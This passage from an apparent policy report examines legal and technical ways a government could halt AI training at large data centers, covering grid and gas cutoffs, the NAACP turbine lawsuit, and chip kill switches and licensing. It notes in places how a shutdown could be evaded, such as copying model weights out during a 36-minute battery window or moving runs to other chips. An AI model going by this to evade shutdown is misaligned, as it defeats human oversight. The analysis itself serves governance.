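Another company may have some control over those turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, reported that about 900 MW of them would belong to a joint venture owned 50.1% by the rental company Solaris Energy Infrastructure and 49.9% by xAI. Solaris might be able to have those turbines switched off, depending on the contract. But in April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy about $2 billion worth of mobile turbines and related equipment, so it may now own more of the fleet outright.

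Abilene depends mainly on the Texas grid, which it reaches through two substations rated at 200 MW and 1,000 MW. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe finished 360 MW of gas turbines there in January 2026. A company statement quoted in Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* describes them as backup for the data halls in place of diesel generators. They could supply about a third of the site's full load. Crusoe has ordered enough turbines to supply nearly all of that load, but hasn't said where it will put them.

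### Disconnecting large users in Texas

An American utility generally has to serve any customer in its area who pays the bills and follows the technical rules. It can't refuse a data center over objections to the customer's software. Governments can override this duty in an emergency, and Texas has recently written the most detailed rules for doing so.

Texas's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, covers sites that ask for a new or larger grid connection and would draw more than 75 MW. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, can have the utility order such a site to run its backup generators or cut its demand, if the generators can carry at least half the site's demand and can't export to the grid. ERCOT must first use nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market.

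A separate provision requires utilities to be able to cut off large customers when ERCOT orders blackouts. It applies only to loads connected after December 31, 2025. Abilene's first two buildings were running by then, but its 1,000 MW substation still looked unfinished in satellite images from mid-January, according to Epoch AI. The provision may therefore cover most of the campus, depending on how Texas treats an expansion. The rule on backup generators probably doesn't apply, because Abilene's turbines can carry only about a third of the load.

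In July 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission applied the law to a planned 260 MW data center that Crusoe was developing with Google next to a wind farm in Armstrong County. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes the order, which requires the data center to disconnect from the grid within 30 minutes, without compensation, when ERCOT tells it to in an emergency. ERCOT should give an hour's warning "when practicable". A neighboring data center was already required to shed 265.5 MW on the same terms, for a combined 525.5 MW.

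Crusoe objected that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and cause data loss. The commission replied that the developer had accepted this risk in exchange for a faster connection. The site must be ready to physically open its breakers if necessary, Utility Dive reported. These conditions bind any later owner of the data center, so selling the site would not remove them.

The order takes the data center off the grid, but it doesn't clearly forbid running the chips on another power supply. Chris Talley of the company GridTracker told Utility Dive that developers would now essentially need enough backup power to carry the whole load, although he called this an untested assumption. If he is right, the rule will push developers to build backup power that makes a utility's breaker less useful for shutting down the chips.

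All these powers depend on trouble on the grid, so Texas couldn't lawfully use them just because a training run looked dangerous. But when a new data center wants to share an existing power plant's connection, the local utility may object for "reasonable cause including a violation of other law". If Texas made certain training runs illegal, a utility might be able to cite that law. It would have to object before the commission's final decision, so it couldn't use this clause to stop a data center that was already running.

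Governments also have more influence over a site still waiting for a grid connection. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's queue, including each site's owners and planned power supply. ERCOT postponed the next stage of its connection studies until the audit was complete. A developer can avoid the queue by staying off the grid entirely, since such projects generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026).

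### Federal emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the US energy secretary much wider powers. In an emergency, the secretary can order power systems to connect temporarily and can order electricity to be generated, delivered or transmitted. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* concludes that this allows "almost any change" to the operation of the electricity system, as long as it is temporary. Under the Department of Energy's regulations in the eCFR, the department can act without a request and can change an order without notice or a hearing. An order can last 90 days, and the department can renew it, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

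The department used this power over data centers several times in 2026. During a January storm, it let ERCOT direct their backup generators to run (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026), and two days later it gave the same authority to Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas. In May, it let PJM curtail power to data centers during a heat wave (Zhang, *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*, 2026).

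PJM came closest to using such an order on July 2, 2026, when demand reached an estimated record of 168,158 MW and some power plants failed. It had asked for authority over sites of at least 50 MW, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). That evening, it warned large users in parts of Maryland, Virginia and Washington that they might have to switch to backup power within 15 minutes (Hanson, *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, 2026). PJM never gave the final order. Micek (2026) reported that customers whom PJM pays to reduce their use in emergencies had already cut about 6,113 MW.

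The July orders wouldn't have stopped a training run at a site with enough generators. They required backup power to operate, which would have freed grid power for homes. They also named batteries as backup, whether or not the batteries were connected to the grid. So the federal government has claimed authority over equipment behind the meter, but has used that authority to keep the equipment running.

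The U.S. Code lists the emergencies that allow these orders: a sudden increase in demand, or a shortage of electricity, equipment, or fuel or water for power plants. *DOE's Use of Federal Power Act Emergency Authority*, from the Department of Energy, notes that the list ends with "or other causes". A government might argue that a dangerous training run is one of those causes.

That argument looks weak. Courts often read a catch-all phrase in light of the list before it, as Judge Contreras did with the definition of a communications provider, and everything in this list concerns the supply of electricity. The statute also lets the secretary order the delivery of electricity, but doesn't mention cutting off a customer for its own sake. The department can justify curtailing a data center in a heat wave because other people need the power, but it would have trouble making that case on a mild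 day when power is plentiful.

The government claims that it alone can decide whether an energy emergency exists. It made that argument in May 2026 while defending an order that kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement, Inside Climate News reported. If courts accepted that view, they would have less room to question a doubtful emergency. The law also applies during any war the United States is engaged in, and its text doesn't require a shortage then. A wartime government would have a better case for cutting off a data center, but it would still be stretching a law about supplying power.

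A legally safer approach would be to wait for a real shortage and include the suspect site among those that have to reduce demand. This would achieve very little, because the training run could resume from a checkpoint once the shortage ended.

### Federal rules on connecting large users

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, ordered six regional grid operators on June 18, 2026, to justify or change their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) explains that the orders didn't change any rules by themselves. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads* (2026) lists the six operators. ERCOT and TVA aren't among them, so this process doesn't directly cover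 Abilene or either Colossus site.

On October 9 FERC rejected most of PJM's own plan to curtail large users that had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators filed new proposals on November 16, and PJM now wants to study large users and new power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

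None of this depends on what a data center computes, and the October ruling suggests that FERC would be uneasy about a rule that did. PJM had treated users differently because of the strain they put on the grid, which is an ordinary concern for a grid operator. If that was suspect, a rule that disconnected one data center for training a model while its neighbor ran an online store would be much harder to defend. The ruling also suggests that rules on cutting off customers belong with the states. A state that wanted to enforce an AI law by cutting off electricity might have to pass that law itself, and could then enforce it only on the part of a site inside its borders.

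### Powers over natural gas

Stopping the gas supply is the main way to cut Colossus 2's power from outside. Under the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, the president can declare an emergency when a severe gas shortage threatens high-priority users such as homes and hospitals, and can then order gas moved to them. State rules also set the order in which gas companies cut off customers in a shortage. Homes are usually cut off last, and turbines that supply only a data center would presumably be among the first to lose their gas.

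As with electricity, these powers depend on a shortage, so the president couldn't use the 1978 law to cut off gas to a training run when supplies were adequate. Another federal law makes informal cooperation harder, because an interstate pipeline company needs FERC's permission to abandon a service. A company that cut off gas just because an official asked it to might be breaking the law.

A gas contract may give the supplier more freedom to stop deliveries. Pipelines sell both a guaranteed service and a cheaper "interruptible" one, which they can stop when other customers need the capacity. A developer that depends entirely on gas would be foolish to rely on the interruptible service, and even that contract wouldn't normally let the pipeline stop deliveries because of the customer's AI research.

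Police or a court could still have the gas or electricity cut to enforce some other law against the developer. The utility would then be carrying out an order that did not depend on energy law. This seems more promising than trying to describe a dangerous model as a power shortage.

### What else a power cut stops

Cutting the power to a shared site such as Colossus 2 stops every company's work there. Breakers inside the building could shut off a single hall or row of racks, but officials would need the developer's help to find the right ones.

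A partial cut doesn't solve this problem, because the developer decides how to use the remaining power and can put training ahead of users. Suppose the hypothetical campus uses 300 MW for training and 200 MW to answer users' questions. If it loses the grid, it still has 350 MW, so the developer can continue training at full speed and drop most of the service to users. If it loses gas instead, it has 200 MW, and the developer could continue training at about two-thirds speed by dropping all service to users.

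An abrupt cut can also harm people who have nothing to do with the site. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, and power plants can't instantly reduce their output when a huge customer disconnects. At full load, Abilene probably draws more electricity than the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 MW according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

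Texas regulators already worry about data centers dropping off the grid unexpectedly. Data centers often disconnect themselves when the voltage dips, to protect their equipment. If several do so at once, the grid loses hundreds or thousands of megawatts of demand, according to an engineering firm quoted by Utility Dive. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that Texas now requires large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances and may order those that fail to do so off the grid. This power to disconnect a site depends only on its electrical behavior, not on what its computers are doing.

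A careful government would therefore warn the grid operator and reduce the load in steps. Such a shutdown would be harder to keep secret from the developer, who could use the time to save a checkpoint and copy it to another site. Even a cut without warning might not prevent this, because the batteries at the hypothetical campus would give the developer 36 minutes after both supplies failed, which is ample time to copy out the weights.

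## The lawsuit over the turbines that power Colossus 2

Under air pollution law, a court can shut down a data center's power plant even when there is no energy emergency. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, asked a federal court in Mississippi to stop xAI, now part of SpaceX, from running the gas turbines that power Colossus 2 until the company had permits. By early November the judge had twice refused to end the case but had not ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

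### Turbines first, permits later

xAI had already built one power plant without permits. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), it had 16 gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis by August 2024 and 35 by the end of March 2025, with a total capacity of 421 MW. An xAI subsidiary later got a permit for a different set of turbines, which may emit up to 87 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done there.

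In July 2025 another xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from Colossus 2. On July 25 Mayo told the state's environmental regulator by email that xAI thought it could run turbines there without permits. The regulator agreed four days later, provided that each turbine stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | What was happening |
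|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | The state had just agreed that they needed no permits |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | Thermal images showed at least nine running |
| January 3, 2026 | 27, with a capacity of 495 MW | The NAACP had not yet given notice of a lawsuit |
| June 2026 | 57 to 59 | The Justice Department asked the court to end the lawsuit |
| October 2026 | 69, perhaps including some already removed | The judge let the lawsuit continue |

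The figures up to January come from the complaint, which relies on aerial photographs and emails from xAI's consultant. Mississippi Today counted 57 turbines in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Earthjustice, the legal group representing the NAACP, counted 59 in *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*. The October figure comes from Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). By any of these counts, xAI more than doubled the number of turbines after the NAACP sued.

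In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that turbines like these need permits before they can run, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. xAI kept running its turbines. In March, Mississippi approved a permanent 1,200 MW plant with 41 turbines on the same land. That permit doesn't cover any of the 27 turbines in the complaint, which are different models.

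The NAACP estimates that each year the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. A plant generally counts as a major source if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, or 10 tons of a hazardous one such as formaldehyde. The NAACP's estimates are well above both thresholds, so the turbines might count as a major source even if the estimates are much too high.

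The permanent plant may emit no more than 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 0.35 tons per megawatt of capacity. That is about a tenth of the rate for the 27 temporary turbines, which is 3.4 tons per megawatt. xAI used the temporary turbines because it wanted electricity before it had the cleaner plant. As it added more of them, the alleged emissions rose to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

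xAI denies that the turbines have harmed air quality. It told an appeals court that the Southaven and Memphis area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that its monitoring and modeling show no violations. The NAACP says recent monitoring has found ozone above the federal standard in both Memphis and the county around Southaven. An area can keep its official status for a while after its air gets worse, so both claims could be true.

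### What the NAACP asked for

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters in citizen suits. For most violations, a group must give 60 days' notice, and it can't sue if the EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" a case. The NAACP gave notice on February 13 and sued 60 days later, on April 14, when neither the EPA nor the state had brought a case.

The NAACP alleged that xAI and MZX Tech built and ran the plant without a state permit, skipped the stricter review for major sources of pollution, and broke the rules on hazardous pollutants. It asked the court to stop the turbines until the companies had permits, require better pollution controls, and impose a penalty of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

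The penalty alone would probably not change xAI's plans. If a court imposed the maximum on all three claims for a full year, the total would be about $136 million:

3 claims × 365 days × $124,426 = $136 million

About three days of Anthropic's rent, at the June rate of $1.25 billion a month, would cover that amount. The court might count violations differently, and a higher count would raise the total. But an order to switch off the turbines is the greater threat to Colossus 2.

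In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* reports that xAI had responded to the lawsuit by adding more turbines. The court scheduled a hearing for August 24.

An injunction limited to the original 27 turbines would have left the data center partly running. It would have cut on-site gas capacity, which Cleanview estimated at about 1,300 MW in May, to roughly 800 MW, or about 65% of what the site needs at full load. SpaceX could have reserved that power for training Grok. An order covering every temporary turbine would have shut down nearly everything, because Colossus 2 had no grid supply at the time.

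### Whether a turbine on a trailer is "mobile"

The Clean Air Act leaves much of the permitting to the states. Each state writes a plan for meeting federal air standards, and once the EPA approves it, federal courts can enforce it. Mississippi's plan requires a permit for any new stationary source of pollution, with 15 kinds of exception. One exception covers "mobile sources", but none covers equipment just because it is temporary.

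The NAACP argued that mobile sources are vehicles like cars and trains, which pollute while they move. Under the federal turbine rules it cited, a turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself and isn't meant to be moved while running, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. xAI had also installed these turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas lines and transformers, and some had exhaust stacks as tall as a three-story building.

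xAI replied that the turbines were mobile and temporary, as the state regulator had agreed. Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on October 30. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, she found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but that this position did not bind the court. She concluded that the plant isn't a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts.

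The ruling seems to take away xAI's main defense, but the NAACP still has to prove the rest of its case. The court might set a lower penalty because of the regulator's letter, since xAI can say that it asked first. Other developers now know that a state official's approval may not protect them from a federal lawsuit.

### The government tries to end the case

On June 15, three days after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models, the Justice Department went to court to protect xAI's power supply. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the department asked to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff alongside the NAACP and then drop the whole case. A plaintiff can normally drop its own case before the defendant answers the complaint, and xAI had not yet answered. The department argued that this rule also let it drop the NAACP's case.

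The department argued that the president's executive power under the Constitution includes deciding when not to punish someone. Any penalties the NAACP won would go almost entirely to the US Treasury, so the department said the NAACP was using the government's power against the government's wishes. The department also argued that Congress meant citizen suits to fill gaps in public enforcement rather than override it.

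*EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that in July the Justice Department sought to fix an apparent mistake by adding the EPA administrator to its motion. The EPA, which had reportedly ruled in January that such turbines need permits, was now supporting an attempt to end the lawsuit over them.

Brown decided on October 19 that the EPA administrator could join the NAACP's case but could not end it. Lin quotes her as writing that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments decline to enforce the law "for whatever reason". The government could still argue against an injunction.

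xAI had made some of the same constitutional arguments in its own motion. It also said that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members and that states had "primary responsibility" for air quality, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Brown rejected the motion on October 30. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue under the Act, as Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, reported. On the constitutional point, she wrote that groups like the NAACP sue in their own name and seek penalties that "redress harm to themselves".

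That reasoning follows *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that a fine paid to the Treasury can help a polluter's neighbors by deterring further pollution. The Justice Department accepted that *Laidlaw* bound Brown, but said it would argue in a higher court that *Laidlaw* was wrong.

The department might do better on appeal. Eight judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, warned in a 2024 Clean Air Act case against ExxonMobil that citizen suits could usurp the government's role as prosecutor. Seven others saw no constitutional problem, partly because the government supported that lawsuit, whereas it opposes this one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private groups can sometimes sue even after a state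 agency has approved a company's conduct.

### The claim that the military needs Grok

The Justice Department supported its motion with a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley described Grok as one of only three advanced proprietary models suitable for critical missions on the military's Secret and Top Secret networks. He said a system using Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, against Iran. Limits on xAI's electricity or computing power could keep the company from improving the military's version of Grok.

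The declaration shows that the military uses Grok, but it's weaker evidence that the military needs the turbines in Southaven. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so the copy of Grok on them presumably doesn't run on Colossus 2. If so, shutting down Colossus 2 would delay new versions of Grok without immediately disabling the one already in use. xAI made a stronger claim in October, telling the Fifth Circuit that an injunction would make Grok "effectively cease to function". That may be true of the public service, but xAI had an obvious reason to describe the harm in the strongest terms.

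In the same filing, xAI warned that a shutdown would also affect hundreds of millions of users and two models run by SpaceX's customers, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Those effects would add to the public harm from an injunction, but serving these customers weakens the argument that the military needs all of the site's power. If electricity ran short, SpaceX could give the military's work priority, although it might then owe its customers money.

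In her October rulings, Brown didn't decide how much the military depends on the site. The Justice Department had told her that its reasons for wanting the case dropped were not for the court to review. Those reasons could matter more when she decides whether to order the turbines shut off, because judges weigh the public interest before granting a preliminary injunction. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted two whale-protection limits that lower courts had placed on the Navy's use of sonar in training, largely because the Navy said it needed the exercises.

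The Pentagon's argument covers training Grok as well as using it. Stanley defended xAI's ability to "improve and upgrade" Grok, which requires computing power for further training. If an official tried to stop a training run at Colossus 2, the Pentagon might therefore argue in court that the run should continue.

### The appeal, the injunction and the phase-out

On September 18, before Brown had ruled on its motion, the Justice Department appealed to the Fifth Circuit, arguing that her delay amounted to a refusal. xAI supported the government's request to pause the case, but the Fifth Circuit denied it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Brown held that the appeal was premature. Now that she has ruled, the government would probably need to file a new appeal to challenge her decision.

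The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP in Brown's court, asking her to declare that the government can end the lawsuit, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. Brown had just rejected the same basic argument, so the department may have filed the claim mainly to preserve the argument for appeal.

Brown had apparently not ruled on the injunction by early November, six months after the NAACP asked for it. In its October filing, xAI had said a hearing on the request was imminent. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Brown's October 30 ruling left open whether xAI had violated the Act.

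Mississippi has ordered a phase-out of the temporary turbines, though the NAACP and xAI don't seem to have agreed on one themselves. xAI says the order sets a retirement date for each temporary turbine and that the company has already removed nearly a dozen. Because the permanent turbines are late, the state gave some of the temporary ones another five months. If the extension for the oldest turbines started when their 12 months ended on August 1, 2026, it would run out around January 1, 2027.

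The case has moved slowly compared with AI training. By December 5, 2026, nearly eight months had passed since the NAACP sued, enough time for two 90-day training runs. A preliminary injunction could come much faster than a final judgment, but in this case even the request for one had taken months.

### How much control an air permit gives

The NAACP will have much less leverage over the data center once the permanent turbines are running. Their planned 1,200 MW is nearly enough for the 1,230 MW that Colossus 2 probably needs at full load, so a court could then ban every temporary turbine with little effect on the chips' operation. xAI might still owe penalties for the earlier period, because under Mississippi's rules a later permit doesn't excuse past violations.

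A permit also has continuing conditions, so regulators or neighbors would have new grounds to act if the plant emitted more than 423 tons of nitrogen oxides in a year. But xAI could usually fix that by cleaning the exhaust or running some turbines less. The NAACP itself estimates that catalytic controls could cut nitrogen oxides by about 90% at the turbines that lack them. The permit limits emissions and doesn't restrict which models the electricity is used to train.

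Air permits give a government more control before a plant exists. To get the permit it needs before building a major source of air pollution, a company must report the expected emissions and show that the plant won't push pollution above federal limits. The public can also comment. Regulators therefore learn about a large new site early and have a legal reason to delay it. Mississippi didn't use this process to slow xAI down. It approved the permanent plant within about eight months of MZX Tech's purchase of the land, and emails quoted in the complaint describe a "rush to get this permit finalized".

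xAI also plans a third data center, Colossus 3, less than a mile from the turbines. In April it had not said publicly how it would power the site. If it needs another gas plant, regulators will have another chance to set conditions, but only Mississippi and the EPA would have direct authority over turbines in Southaven. Tennessee officials could not refuse a Mississippi plant its permit, even if it powered chips in Memphis.

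If the federal government had wanted the Southaven turbines off, it could have used the Clean Air Act much more forcefully than the NAACP can. According to the Justice Department's own motion, the EPA can issue orders, impose penalties and sue for an injunction, and in some cases it can block construction that a state has approved. Unlike the NAACP, it doesn't have to give 60 days' notice or have members who breathe the polluted air. If the government sued because officials feared the AI model, it would still need to prove a violation of the Act, but courts seldom question its choice of whom to sue.

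Public authorities mostly sided with xAI. Mississippi's regulator approved the turbines, and Governor Tate Reeves wrote to the Justice Department that shutting them down would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption" to the state's economy. The EPA and the Pentagon supported the attempt to end the lawsuit. Only the judge let it continue, at the request of private plaintiffs whose members live near the plant and say its pollution and noise disturb them. Residents have brought a separate proposed class action over the noise, and xAI and SpaceX asked a court to narrow it, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

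A group worried about AI could bring a similar case if it had members near an unpermitted plant, whatever its real motive. The neighbors' ability to sue independently would also be a problem for a government trying to negotiate a shutdown with a developer. The government could promise that its own agencies wouldn't act against the power plant, but under Brown's ruling it couldn't promise that the neighbors wouldn't sue.

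## Chip makers, network carriers and lenders as points of control

Even a developer that owns its site and generates its own electricity usually buys its chips from another company, sends data over other companies' fiber and borrows some of the money. A government might ask those companies to stop a training run, but on the public evidence, none of them could quickly stop one contained in a single site. Chip makers have no known way to switch off chips they have sold, carriers can only cut the site off from the network, and a lender would have to wait for a default and then probably go to court.

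### Whether Nvidia can switch off a chip it has sold

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) covered the statement in August, shortly after China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in a chip sold there. Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny having kill switches, but there seems to be no public evidence of one in its chips or in those of its main rivals.

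Whoever runs the site can already switch off the chips remotely, through the small management computer inside each server. Nvidia writes much of the low-level software for its chips, so in principle it could write an update that disabled them. But the developer decides when to install updates and has little reason to change working software in the middle of a run.

### Software that reports where a chip is

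Nvidia offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can show where chips are. Customers use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records are used in Commerce Department audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia describes its fleet-management software as "opt-in" in a headline, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025) reported that the location service has no kill switch.

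On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, which leaves out American developers. The tool covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, less than a quarter of the number at Colossus 2.

A chip could also prove its location by answering a timed signal. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which servers around the world contact the chip and measure how long it takes to respond, and the chip uses a secret key to show that the answer is its own. Signals in fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If an answer takes 10 milliseconds there and back, the chip can be no more than 1,000 km from the server:

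10 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can seem nearer only if someone extracts its key and answers from another machine. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues judged that tamper-resistant location tracking did not even have a working prototype.

This kind of check is useful for catching smugglers. It would add very little at Colossus 2, whose location is public, and with a 1,000 km radius it wouldn't detect the owner moving chips across Memphis.

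### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of check, but only on chips abroad. The original bill, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

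Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the revision gives the department a year instead, and that periodic on-site audits could meet its requirements without any signal from the chip. The department could require stronger mechanisms later, but their deadlines might be as late as about four years after the law passed. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also worries that owners could move chips before a scheduled audit. An amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026), dated June 28, keeps the one-year deadline and applies the main requirement to chips sent to or transferred within a foreign country.

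In November, lawmakers were considering the bill as one of three chip measures for the annual defense bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval they needed to join the package. Congress had not passed the package by December 4. If it does, the act will not track the chips in Memphis or Abilene or give anyone a way to disable them.

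The industry is divided over whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

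### Chips that need a renewed license

Foster wants to go further. He plans a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. He hasn't published the details, but researchers have worked out similar ideas. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, discuss one called offline licensing. A scheme of that kind could work like this:

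1. The chip maker builds in a secret key, a counter that the owner can't reset, and a circuit that checks licenses.
2. A licensing office signs a file that lets one particular chip do a limited amount of work, say 30 days' worth.
3. The chip checks the signature, starts working and counts down.
4. Before the allowance runs out, the owner asks for another file. The office can ask where the chip is and what it is doing.
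5. If the office agrees, the owner loads the new file, which can arrive on a memory stick. If it refuses, the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out.

The licensing office would stop a run by refusing to renew licenses, so how quickly the run stops depends on how long each license lasts. If all the chips in a cluster had 30-day licenses that expired together, a refusal would take 15 days on average to stop the run. If the licenses expired on different days, the cluster would lose about a thirtieth of its chips each day. With daily licenses, a refusal would stop the run within 24 hours, but a day-long breakdown at the office would stop every licensed chip in the country.

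Refusing licenses would be more selective than cutting the power, because the office could refuse them for some chips and not others. But it would need to know which chips were training which model, and the developer could move the training run to other chips whose licenses had not yet expired.

None of this would work on the chips already in Colossus 2 or Abilene, because they lack the counter or circuit. A software update could imitate the scheme, but the developer controls the machines and could refuse the update or remove it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart discussed adding a separate tamper-resistant processor to existing chips, and thought one version could be ready for this use in less than two years. Technicians would have to fit it to every server. A government that could get technicians into the building could already have the machines switched off, so a retrofit makes more sense as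 a condition for letting a site keep running.

Old chips will matter less as companies add new ones. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip needed a license, the older, unlicensed chips would provide only a tenth of the total two years after licensing began. But they would still provide as much computing as the whole world had when it began, so a developer who collected enough of them could still train a model as large as any from that time.

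### The switch as a target

Nvidia objects to kill switches mainly because anyone who broke into one could use it. The company notes that its chips also run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, and calls a built-in switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip designed to let the US government read messages. Researchers found flaws that could let people tamper with the system, and the mere existence of government access reduced trust in it.

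A law could exempt the chips in hospital scanners, but a hacker who stopped every large data center would still do enormous damage. The design of the licensing scheme is a better safeguard. A thief who stole the office's signing key could issue false licenses and let forbidden runs continue, but that wouldn't stop anyone's chips. To stop them, an attacker would have to block renewals until the old licenses ran out, so 30-day licenses would give the office some time to recover.

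The delay that provides that protection also helps a developer who is defying an order, and shortening the license would give up some of the protection. The reply also doesn't cover a flaw in the licensing circuit itself, which an attacker might use to disable chips directly and which the maker might be unable to repair after sale. A slow license therefore seems defensible on security grounds, while an instant switch in every chip seems much harder to justify.

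Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some American car lenders install devices that stop a car from starting when the buyer misses payments. Buyers agree to this in the contract. Similar consent from chip buyers would address Nvidia's complaint about controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but not its complaint about hackers.

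### Running without spare parts

Nvidia could refuse to replace broken chips, but a cluster shrinks slowly. The best-known failure figures are now history: in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers described 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times and faults in the chips' main memory another 72 times. If each of those 220 faults had permanently cost Meta one chip, the yearly loss would have been about 9%:

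220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 0.09

Failures now seem to come faster. At the rate Meta's engineers gave in 2026, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If broken chips caused the same share of failures as in 2024, about 53%, the cluster would lose 42 chips a day, or 15% in a year. The table applies both rates to the chips still working.

| Time without spares | Chips left at the 2024 rate | Chips left at the 2026 rate |
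|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 90 days | 97,800 | 96,300 |
| 1 year | 91,300 | 85,800 |
| 3 years | 76,200 | 63,100 |

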